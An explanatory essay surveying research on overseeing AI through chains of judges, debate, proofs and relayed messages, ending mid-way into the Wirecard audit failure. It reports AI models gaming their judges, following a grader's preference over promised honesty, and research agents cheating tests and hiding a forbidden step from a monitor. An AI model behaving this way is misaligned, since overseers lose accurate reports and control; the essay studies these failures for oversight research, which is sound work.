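In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) drop the requirement to write everything out. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. Bob can now win without finding the flaw, because if neither of them can locate it, Alice can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong.

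In the 1,000-step argument with one false step, Bob can say that each step has a 99.9 percent chance of being true. This is a fair estimate for someone who can't tell which step is false, and it puts the conclusion in serious doubt because the conclusion depends on all 1,000 steps. Alice can't tell which step is false either, so she has no good place to attack.

But Bob can do the same to a sound argument. If all 1,000 steps are true, his 99.9 percent is wrong by only a tenth of a percentage point at each step, which is too little for Alice to prove. She needs an argument that doesn't depend on such small differences, a property that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. If her conclusion holds as long as 900 of the 1,000 steps are true, Bob has to bring his average probability down to about 90 percent to cast doubt on it. At least one of his figures is then wrong by about ten points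 or more, and Alice can challenge it.

The paper proves that an honest prover wins against any estimator if she can present a stable argument made up of claims she can settle. It also proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, and needs only about as much computing power as the prover. An unstable argument therefore loses whether or not it is true. This is the safer way for oversight to fail, because the judge rejects some good work but doesn't accept bad work.

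Irving stresses that the prover must know the answers to her own smaller claims. Otherwise, a mathematician could rewrite almost any problem so that it appeared to have plenty of independent evidence, even if the prover could not evaluate any of it.

No one knows how much real work satisfies these conditions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare a stable argument to a program with so many tests that no single one is decisive. The comparison fits ordinary software better than it fits a mathematical proof, where one false step can invalidate the whole, or a claim that a program contains no hidden fault. The theorem also assumes that the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator finds a nearly best reply, which training may not achieve.

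An early version of the paper contained an error in its main theorem because of the way it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and are now among the paper's authors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, still lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate needs, along with good human input and a guarantee that training explores enough possibilities.

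### Proofs that travel with the data

Debate and refereed delegation both need someone who will object, but proof-carrying data, which Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer proposed in 2010, does not. Each party in a chain receives a message with a short proof attached, carries out its own step, and passes on the result with a new proof. The new proof shows that the party followed an agreed rule and that the message it received had a valid proof. The latest proof therefore covers every step so far. The last recipient checks this one proof and doesn't have to trust any of the parties who handled the message.

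Suppose the crew's gauge signs each reading, the plant manager's computer calculates how fast the pipes are thinning, and the division head's computer ranks the plants. The board could then use a proof to confirm that the ranking follows from the signed readings by the agreed calculation. A signed record of delegation would show only who had vouched for each figure. Even the proof can't show that the gauge was accurate or that the crew measured the pipe bends.

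Proof-carrying data works only if a computer can decide whether each party followed the rule, as it can for "add these numbers" but not for "summarise this report fairly". A party could prove that a particular AI model wrote the summary, but this would not show that the summary is fair. Likewise, someone could prove that a program meets its formal specification, but the specification may leave out something that matters.

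The computation required is another obstacle. Arun and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a computation cryptographically took at least 10,000 times as much work as running it. For a neural network with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, proving a single training step took about 15 minutes.

The last recipient also has to trust the cryptography. In Chiesa and Tromer's original design, each party used a tamper-resistant card that signed its inputs, so everyone had to trust whoever made the cards. Later designs replaced the cards with assumptions about what nobody can feasibly compute, such as the existence of collision-resistant hash functions. Many also assume that anyone who can produce a valid proof has the data it refers to, or that the output of a hash function can stand in for a verifier's random questions.

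These assumptions have not held up equally well. Researchers have found collisions for two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so neither is suitable. In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that using a hash function in place of random questions can fail. They constructed proofs of false statements about specially designed programs, and the verifier accepted them. Designs based on elliptic curves would fail against a large enough quantum computer, a threat that hash-based designs largely avoid. Nobody has proved that collision-resistant hash functions exist, and doing so would also solve a major open problem by proving that P differs from NP. A principal therefore has to ask which hash function and proof system are in use, because a new algorithm could break one and leave the others intact.

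### One person questioning one model

Most people who use an AI model have neither a rival model nor a formal proof. They can only ask the model questions and check some of what it tells them. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when this justifies accepting a claim the person could not have established alone.

In the main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker has overlapping sessions. She then draws requirements at random, asks the model for the records relevant to each one, and compares them with the originals. If any check fails, she rejects the schedule. Each passed check counts as evidence for the schedule, and she accepts it once the evidence reaches a level she set in advance.

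If there are J requirements and she carries out each check correctly with probability c, a schedule with a single conflict passes one check with a probability of at most:

1 − c/J

Suppose a schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, and a checker who examines that requirement notices the conflict 90 percent of the time. The schedule passes a check of one randomly chosen requirement with probability 0.991, so she needs 332 passes in a row to reduce the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 5 percent. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if her slips are independent, would miss the conflict 1 percent of the time. Random checks work much better when each one has a good chance of exposing an error. For example, a quick random test for the multiplication of two large tables of numbers catches a wrong result at least half the time. Five correctly performed tests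 leave at most about a 3 percent chance of accepting a wrong result.

More checks also give the organiser more chances to reject a good schedule by mistake. If she gets 99.9 percent of checks right, she needs 299 passes, and a good schedule is guaranteed only a 74 percent chance of passing them all. If she gets 90 percent right, the guaranteed chance is practically zero. Zhang and colleagues show that splitting a review into small checks helps only if each check becomes easy enough to make up for the larger number.

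Zhang and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the claim stays fixed during the review, the checks have a known chance of exposing an error whatever the model answers, and the person performs them reliably. For the person to accept true claims dependably, the model must also supply the right records. The person can ask other questions, but answers that merely sound convincing don't count as evidence. The guarantee doesn't cover contested judgments, tasks whose evidence is unavailable, or claims about how a program behaves on every possible input.

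They have not tested the method on people. In their simulations, a second AI model took the person's place and questioned the first without following the prescribed checks. On a set of very hard exam questions, one such questioner accepted 32 percent of the wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25 percent of the right ones.

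## Experiments on AI models judging other AI models

Researchers usually test a judge model on questions whose answers they know but hide from it, then count how many of its verdicts are correct. Only the researchers can check the verdicts against the known answers. Most of these tests involve a single link of delegated trust.

### Summaries of summaries and judges of judges

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) describes an early test with several links. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise passages from novels, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. Each layer is a link, because the layer above works from its summaries and not from the novel. The people who rated the model's work during training hadn't read the books either.

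To evaluate the final summaries, the researchers paid people to read 40 recent books in full. About 5 percent of the model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. Many others read like lists of events, which is likely when each layer works from only a piece of the plot.

In *RECURSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge answers against a list of criteria. A copy of the same model read the judge's reasoning and scored it, and those scores were the judge's only reward. The chain therefore has two links, the judge and the copy, and no human verdict enters the reward.

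At first, the judge and the copy both answered yes or no to each criterion. Training then made the model more likely to say yes in either role, so the reward rose but accuracy did not. The researchers fixed this by having the copy give a single score from 0 to 4. Accuracy on human-verified cases rose by 12.9 points for one model, and by 5.2 and 3.9 points for two others.

The improvement doesn't last indefinitely. Late in training, the judge kept getting better on hard cases of a familiar kind while the copy's scores drifted away from the correct ones. Liu and colleagues decide when to stop by tracking an index:

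index = (judge's accuracy + 2 × copy's accuracy) / 3

The copy counts double because training compares two of its scores at a time, and either score can be wrong. Calculating the index requires 100 prompts with human-verified answers, so the method still depends on a small amount of human verification. Choosing the stopping point on those prompts inflates the gains measured on them, but the models also improved on separate tests in medicine and other fields.

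### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI used a small model supervising a much larger one as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained the large model with those labels, mistakes included, as its only supervision.

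The larger model often became more accurate than its supervisor. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, the best method for language tasks closed nearly 80 percent of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached with correct labels. When the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, ordinary training on the supervisor's labels closed only about 10 percent of the gap.

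Burns and colleagues also tried a chain. The smallest model labelled examples for a slightly larger one, which then labelled examples for the next, up to the largest. Compared with direct supervision by the smallest model, the chain improved results on chess puzzles, improved them a little on language tasks and made no difference to predicting preferred replies. Of these early experiments, this one is the closest to nested oversight, but the models only passed labels along, and none had been trained to get the next to accept a bad label.

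Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined why some students gain more than others. They needed to measure how alike two models' mistakes are, beyond the agreement that accurate models show anyway. The basic formula is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of questions. If this happens on 91 percent of questions instead, their similarity is 0.5, and they are wrong together on 5.5 percent of questions rather than 1 percent. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the models' stated probabilities.

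They then repeated the one-link experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. The students started at 75.1 percent accuracy and reached 82.5 percent after training on labels from supervisors that scored 79.2 percent. Students gained most on tasks where their errors differed from the supervisor's. Although the "weak" supervisors were smaller than their students, they had already trained on the task and were on average more accurate, so the result is little evidence about supervising a model that is already better at the job.

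AI judges also favor models whose mistakes resemble their own. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-form answers to exam questions without an answer key, and all nine showed this bias even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of them, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 percent of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

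Choosing a judge from another company may not solve this. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of models from 2024 or earlier. If the pattern continues, adding AI judges to a panel will help less when the judges are capable than when they are weak.

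### What debate is compared with

Debate looks good in experiments partly because researchers compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent of the time with consultancy.

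*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Weaker AI judges answered correctly 76 percent of the time and human judges 88 percent, compared with 48 and 60 percent without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on other tasks. All three studies had one layer of delegation, in which a judge relied on whoever argued the case.

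A model that people use chooses its own answer and is usually right. If it is right 75 percent of the time, a judge who always agrees with it scores 75 percent, so an oversight method is only useful if it does better. Kenton and colleagues also tested this harder comparison with AI judges and found no consistent advantage for debate, which made judges more accurate when the model was wrong but less accurate when it was right.

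In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of people who relied on a single link, an AI model, with that of the model itself. In their first study, 192 participants answered two-choice questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They knew the model was right most of the time but not always. Participants were right 55 percent of the time on their own and 71 percent after questioning the model. The model was right 75 percent of the time, so they would have done better to copy its answers.

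Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. Accuracy on those questions matters more for oversight than overall accuracy, because a judge can improve on the model's answers only when the model is mistaken.

In the second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online after reading the model's answer. Some also received a list of points to check, written by the same model. The freelancers were right 73 percent of the time with the list and 74 percent without it. Ten people who did the research without any AI help also averaged 73 percent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

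Doing their own research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including those who earned $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people found support for some of the model's statements and so became more confident in its conclusion. Unlike most judges in these experiments, the freelancers could check facts in sources the model didn't control, but many still used those sources to confirm what they had already read.

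Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse. Participants may have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, an advantage that shrinks as models answer more questions correctly. The 2025 studies used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and neither study tested a full debate.

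When Zhang and colleagues instructed a model to defend wrong answers, a second model that questioned it rejected most of the defences. In their ordinary simulations, however, the questioner's acceptance was a good sign of a correct answer in only some pairs of models.

### Training against a judge

Recchia and colleagues' participants could not change the model they were judging. When a model is trained on a judge's verdicts, it can learn to make errors that the judge misses.

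*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), which surveys AI systems that improve themselves in loops, cites a clear case from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026). A small Qwen model answered school mathematics problems in a format that kept it from reasoning at length, which limited its accuracy. The same model then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones, and training made the kind of answers it accepted more likely. The judge was the only link in the chain. Zhou used the correct answers only to measure the result.

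After two rounds of training, the share of answers the judge passed had risen from 72 to 94 percent, but the share that were right had stayed at about 20 percent.

Zhou also had other models judge the answers from before and after the first round of training. They had played no part in it, but most of them accepted far more of the wrong answers afterwards:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
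|---|---|---|
| The model itself (Qwen, 4 billion parameters) | 65% | 91% |
| Larger Qwen (14 billion) | 57% | 77% |
| Llama (8 billion) | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma (12 billion) | 76% | 92% |
| Small Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

Even when a panel of judges must be unanimous, training can teach a model to make errors that all of them miss. When Zhou rewarded a model for satisfying all three judges, the share of wrong answers that passed all three rose from 41 to 73 percent.

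A simple identity shows when this is most dangerous. Let a be the share of answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. Then:

pass rate − a = (1 − a)·f − a·m

The gap can never exceed the model's error rate, 1 − a, so it has the most room to grow on hard tasks, where the model gets many answers wrong. When the model could reason at length and started out 84 percent accurate, the gap after training was only about 9 points. On a test of factual truthfulness that the model mostly passed, the judge slightly underrated it. Even at low accuracy, the failure doesn't always occur; it appeared in only three of five runs with a Gemma model.

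Selecting outputs by an AI judge's ratings can widen the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true one, even without any training. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and selected those the judge rated highest. The gap grew from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of selected programs that passed their tests rose only from 27 to 29 percent.

In mathematics, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2 percent. Training with a reward from a judge that solved the problem without seeing the model's answer also prevented the inflation.

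This remedy depends on the judge being able to solve the problem. When free to reason, the mathematics judge could solve 93 percent of the problems, far more than the deliberately hampered model it was judging. In programming, writing its own solution first narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points for a larger judge, but widened it for the smallest judge, whose solutions were mostly wrong. An overseer weaker than the model it oversees is in the same position as the smallest judge.

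Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies and found that in 24 of them, gains on a loop's own measure carried over only partly, or not at all, to an independent check. These figures don't give a failure rate, because most studies don't report both scores in a form that would reveal a difference. The problem can also occur without an AI judge. In a robotics study by Jiaming Wang, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests for 123 rounds, but the robot never completed the target task. It had learned to stop exactly on the boundary of the region that the test counted as reached.

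### Models that side with their grader

A model may also do well because it has learned to work out what its grader rewards. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, this model behaves exactly like one that follows the developer's wishes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two:

1. Take two copies of a model.
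2. Train one copy on invented documents which say that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
3. Train the other on documents that say the reverse.
4. Give both the same task and compare what they do.

The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run for capabilities, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete the work only by breaking the promise. An earlier version broke it 40 percent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 24 percent when they said it rewarded honesty. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the effect of the grader's stated preference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

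The documents probably changed more than this one belief. Both sets lowered the earlier version's rate of broken promises, perhaps because so much of their text was about honesty. The comparison between copies partly controls for this, since both copies were given text about honesty. The same pattern appeared, on average, across 14 coding tests involving matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use. Over the run, the model increasingly followed the grader over users or developers, while its preference between users and developers changed little.

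Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another OpenAI model that others had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring. On average, it shifted 86 points towards the grader's preference, against 33 for the unmodified model. These models resemble Prendergast's engineer, who reports a figure close to her boss's estimate. The grader is the only link in these tests. In a longer chain, a trusted model would grade the next one, and good marks would not show how the graded model behaves when it expects a different grader, or none.

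### Research with a score and research judged by opinion

Two studies from August 2026 asked AI models to do parts of alignment research. Tests could measure success in one study, but only experts' opinions could in the other.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to reduce in small open models, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them, and saw the scores on three to five tests. Each test measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

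fraction closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. This mean is zero if any test shows no improvement, so a method could not score well by excelling on one test and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected methods that damaged general ability, and for each failure they kept one test hidden from the agents.

The leading method improved performance on the hidden test for all ten failures. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The variety of tests mattered, because the gains didn't carry over when agents had only one test to improve on.

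For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing an idea. Together they covered seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The conditions were unequal because the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore treat the result as evidence that AI can search for promising methods at a scale people can't match.

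The study used a single AI monitor to read the agents' code before scoring and reject methods that broke the rules. The researchers excluded 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8 and may have shared the agents' blind spots. The hidden tests limited the damage from anything it missed, because they didn't depend on its verdict.

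No such test exists for deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models' choices between two proposals for AI safety experiments match those of experienced researchers. The judging model is the only link in this experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and the researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

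Estimated agreement between researchers was 53 percent before discussion. It rose to 68 percent after discussion for strong preferences, and to 77 percent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The 92 remaining pairs are therefore the ones experts find easiest to agree on. Even on these, the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts 60 percent of the time, and almost every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

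Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69 percent right. This implies that it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging such pairs give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question. Developers might be able to correct this specific fault, and the overall score could then rise quickly.

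Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored about as well as guessing. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little.

The two percentages give only a rough comparison between the model and people. A reader commenting on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. The researchers or the model might do better with more time. No independent evidence shows that the experts chose the better proposals, so a model that disagrees with them could sometimes be right.

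The two studies suggest that research by AI agents can already be useful where a test the agents can't see decides whether it worked, and that AI judgment is a poor replacement for that test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why relying on AI judgment instead is dangerous. People will know if AI agents fail to find a way to align the next model, but if the research looks convincing and contains an error that neither people nor the agents notice, people will go ahead with false confidence.

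### One link and a known answer

Except for *TASTE*, which measures agreement instead of correctness, the judging experiments used tasks that somebody could check. A judge that does well on such tasks may do equally well on harder ones, but it may have relied on knowledge that it will lack there, as Zhou's mathematics judge did.

These experiments are also limited to a single link. Engels and colleagues multiplied one-link results to estimate how a longer chain would perform, which works only if each link behaves in the chain as it did alone. That is doubtful because Goel and colleagues found that models make similar errors, which makes failures coincide, and Højmark and colleagues found models that acted to please their grader, so a link's behaviour can depend on who is judging it. A fuller test would place several judges in a line, train each on the verdicts of the one above, and hide the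 correct answers from all of them.

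## Relay experiments with people and language models

Researchers have tested longer chains mostly on passing along a message, which is a simpler task than judging. They know what the first link received, so they can compare it with what the last link delivers.

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett described relay experiments with people in *Remembering* (1932). One person read a short text and wrote it down from memory, the next read that version and did the same, and so on. Bartlett called the method serial reproduction. Stories became shorter and more conventional, unfamiliar elements disappeared, and names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings.

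More recent experiments have measured how much of a claim is lost in retelling, and how much of the information about its reliability. For *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) paid people to listen to economic forecasts and pass them on in voice messages. Other people heard either the original or the retelling and then stated their own beliefs. Graeber and colleagues found that retelling lost more than twice as much of the information about a claim's reliability as of the claim itself. *Lost in Transmission*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that reliable and unreliable forecasts had similar effects on listeners after a single retelling. If a pipe crew said "probably fine, but we couldn't reach the bends", the plant manager would probably repeat "probably fine" and leave out the uninspected bends.

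### What managers send up

Unlike Bartlett's participants, who had to pass something on, a manager can decide to pass on nothing. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, asked whether middle managers send more or fewer ideas up when they have more superiors above them. Information economists, following a 1986 model by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, expect more, because a manager can rely on his superiors to stop a bad idea that he sends up, but they cannot recover a good idea that he rejects. Organisational psychologists expect fewer, because managers may fear criticism for sending up a bad idea, or may stop bothering when the decision isn't theirs.

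The field data come from a consumer-goods company with about 50,000 employees, which collected ideas from its staff between 2006 and 2008. A middle manager read each idea and decided whether it might matter to the whole company, locally, both or neither. Senior managers saw only the ideas that middle managers thought might matter to the whole company. Across 9,765 ideas, managers in more hierarchical business units sent fewer up. Each additional manager at a unit's second-highest level was associated with roughly 10 percent fewer ideas sent up. Hierarchy had no visible effect on which ideas managers kept for local use, so managers in more hierarchical units don't seem to have been stricter in general. But the company had only three business units, and some other difference between them could explain the pattern.

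Reitzig and Maciejovsky then had 60 students each play an employee with one or two computer-simulated superiors. In each round, a student saw rough quality estimates for ten ideas, could pay to learn the exact quality of up to six, and chose which to send up. Everyone earned more when the organisation made fewer mistakes. After 20 rounds, one group carried on as before. A second group paid a fine for every bad idea it sent up, to represent fear of criticism. A third paid a fee for every idea, good or bad, to represent lack of control.

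| Cost of sending ideas up | Change in ideas sent up (out of ten) with a second superior |
|---|---|
| None | +0.1 |
| Fine for each bad idea | −0.1 |
| Fee for every idea | −2.0 |

The increase in the first row is too small to distinguish from zero. In an earlier pilot, however, engineering undergraduates who faced neither cost sent up more ideas when they had more superiors, as the economists predict.

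The fee had a much larger effect than the fine, but students paid the fee on every idea and the fine only on mistakes. Reitzig and Maciejovsky had also set the amounts so that, in both groups, sending up fewer ideas would pay better with two superiors than with one. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to such deterrents, but not how large the deterrents are in a real firm. If they are large, the principal is unlikely to notice, because rejected ideas never reach the principal.

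### What language models lose

No link in the following experiments gains anything from changing the message, so the losses come from relaying alone.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back 100 times. The models were versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma with seven to nine billion parameters. Another model scored the results by splitting them into single statements and checking each one against the original.

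In one news item, a court had fined a lorry driver after his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After the item had been translated into Thai and back ten times, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 100 times, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock. The number 50,000 survived, but it was now in dollars and no longer referred to the car's value.

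Llama's factual score fell more than four times as fast when news was translated through Thai as when it was translated through French. In the most complicated chain, each round passed the text through four other languages, with a model picked at random for each translation. After ten rounds, about 5 percent of the statements still agreed with the original. Stricter prompts reduced the loss of accuracy, as did a lower temperature, which makes a model's word choices less random.

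Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and only English text. Each link received only the previous message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They sent a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries through 100 links, repeated this 100 times, and tracked 26 details. On average, 8.8 details survived, and most losses occurred within the first 20 links. The text shrank to about 50 words. Asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader recovered almost nothing.

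Some kinds of detail survived more often than others. The city's name was in every final message, and sums of money and quantities usually lasted. About a third of the dates survived. Percentages, quotations and hedges (words that mark a claim as uncertain) mostly disappeared within a few links, and hedges had a half-life of one link.

Disagreement also faded as texts were relayed. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a balanced text that set out three views on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three views was still recognisable at the end, and 41 percent of the final texts no longer mentioned that each approach had drawbacks.

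### How a tentative claim comes to sound certain

The library story contained only two hedges, so it is weak evidence by itself. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied the effect directly by asking five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific findings and radiology reports, then having another model judge which version sounded more certain. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as one possible explanation for a feature on a chest X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

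The effect can build up along a chain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the medical examples after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came at the first paraphrase. Different prompts reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it. Making the models always choose the most likely next word made it worse, although low temperature had protected the facts in Mohamed and colleagues' translations. A setting that preserves facts may therefore still change how confidently they are stated.

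These figures depend on judging which of two sentences sounds more certain, and human annotators agreed only weakly on this. The judging model still matched their average opinion better than a typical annotator did.

In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain, and rated their assertiveness from 0 to 10. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 links, all of them were close to 4.4. The most tentative versions had become more assertive, and the overconfident ones had become less assertive by a larger amount.

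So a chain makes claims that started with very different degrees of confidence sound alike, rather than making every claim sound more certain. Graeber and colleagues' listeners similarly responded alike to good and bad forecasts. A tentative claim arrives sounding firmer than its source intended, and the principal can no longer tell it apart from one its source was sure of. There is little in the text itself to alert the principal, since people who read relayed texts rated them as more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer of the facts.

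*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that summarising removed conversational hedges but largely kept formal ones. An engineer's "I'm not too sure about this one" may therefore be easier to lose than a stated margin of error. But people can drop formal qualifications too, as the warnings missing from the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons show.

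### Whether capable models repair errors

A strong model can relay plain facts almost without loss. For *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote handover notes that each contained twelve facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what nobody was allowed to do. Each of six links had to pass on the complete note, and a strong model then answered twelve questions using only the last version. When the links were DeepSeek-V4-flash, at least 97.3 percent of the answers were correct in all five message formats. Every answer was correct when the links wrote ordinary prose under an instruction to convey every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. When the links were a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, between 61 and 82 percent of the answers were correct, depending on the format.

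Ao and colleagues' five-stage teams did far worse. According to Zeng, this is because stages in such systems transform the content, whereas these links only had to restate it. The notes also contained no hedges, so the high scores don't show that a strong model would preserve a source's doubts.

Format mattered mainly for the weak model. When it had to put the facts into a fixed set of named fields, it lost about 20 percent of them at the first link but only 5 percentage points more over the next five. When it was told to write exact prose, it kept 96 percent at first, but this later fell to 82 percent. Information seems more likely to be passed on once it is in a fixed field. A field for the source's confidence might help preserve that too, but Zeng did not try one.

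Zeng also tested what happens to an error by having a program replace the name of a task's owner with a wrong one after the third link. Three links later, the wrong name remained in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the swap, the right name remained about as often, in 86 to 100 percent. The error did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts.

This test used only the weak model, and nothing in the note showed that the name was wrong, so even a perfect reader could not have corrected it. A more capable model might notice a total that doesn't add up or two deadlines that conflict, but none of these experiments tested that. When the message contains no clue to the error, a more capable link is probably more likely to pass the error on intact, because it copies more faithfully.

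### The instruction to be accurate

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models, raises an objection to some relay experiments. If researchers tell every link to be accurate and then find that the chain is accurate, they may have measured only how well the model follows instructions.

The audit's researchers reran an earlier telephone-game experiment, passing messages through chains of 15 GPT-3.5 links, with 100 chains in each condition. When they removed the instruction to relay the message "as accurately as possible", its meaning drifted significantly faster. Chains without that instruction did not differ significantly from chains told to be as inaccurate as possible, but the comparison was too noisy to show that the two were equal.

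The objection is strongest against studies that use language models as stand-ins for people, because nobody gives such an instruction to people spreading a rumour. The audit exempts studies of how groups of machines behave, and most of the relay research described here is of that kind. A developer building a chain of AI overseers can put the instruction in every prompt, so measuring its effect is useful.

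The objection does limit comparisons between experiments. Zeng's strong model, told to pass on everything, kept at least 97 percent of its facts, while Ghafouri and Ferrara's, told to pass on what was important, kept 34 percent of its details. The chains also differed in length and in the kind of text, so the gap is little evidence of which model relays better. Telling a model to keep everything is also not enough by itself. Mohamed and colleagues' standard prompt told the models to preserve all of the original meaning, but the lorry driver still disappeared from the text.

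## Three failures in corporate reporting chains

The links in the relay experiments had little to lose and few ways to check what they received, whereas auditors, regulators and project managers usually have more at stake and more ways to check. Official inquiries into three disasters reconstructed what people in these roles knew, what they could have checked and whom they told.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. The missing money belonged to its third-party acquiring business. Partner firms in Asia processed card payments for merchants that Wirecard found, and owed Wirecard a share of the fees. The three main partners were PayEasy in the Philippines, Al Alam in Dubai and Senjo in Singapore. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’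 report*, this business generated half of Wirecard's revenue and all of its profits on paper.

The partners paid little of the money to Wirecard. Most of it supposedly went to a trustee, who kept it in bank accounts as security against losses by the partners. Shareholders relied on Wirecard's auditor, EY, to confirm that the money was there. EY relied on Wirecard's executives, the partners and the trustee, and the trustee dealt with the bank.

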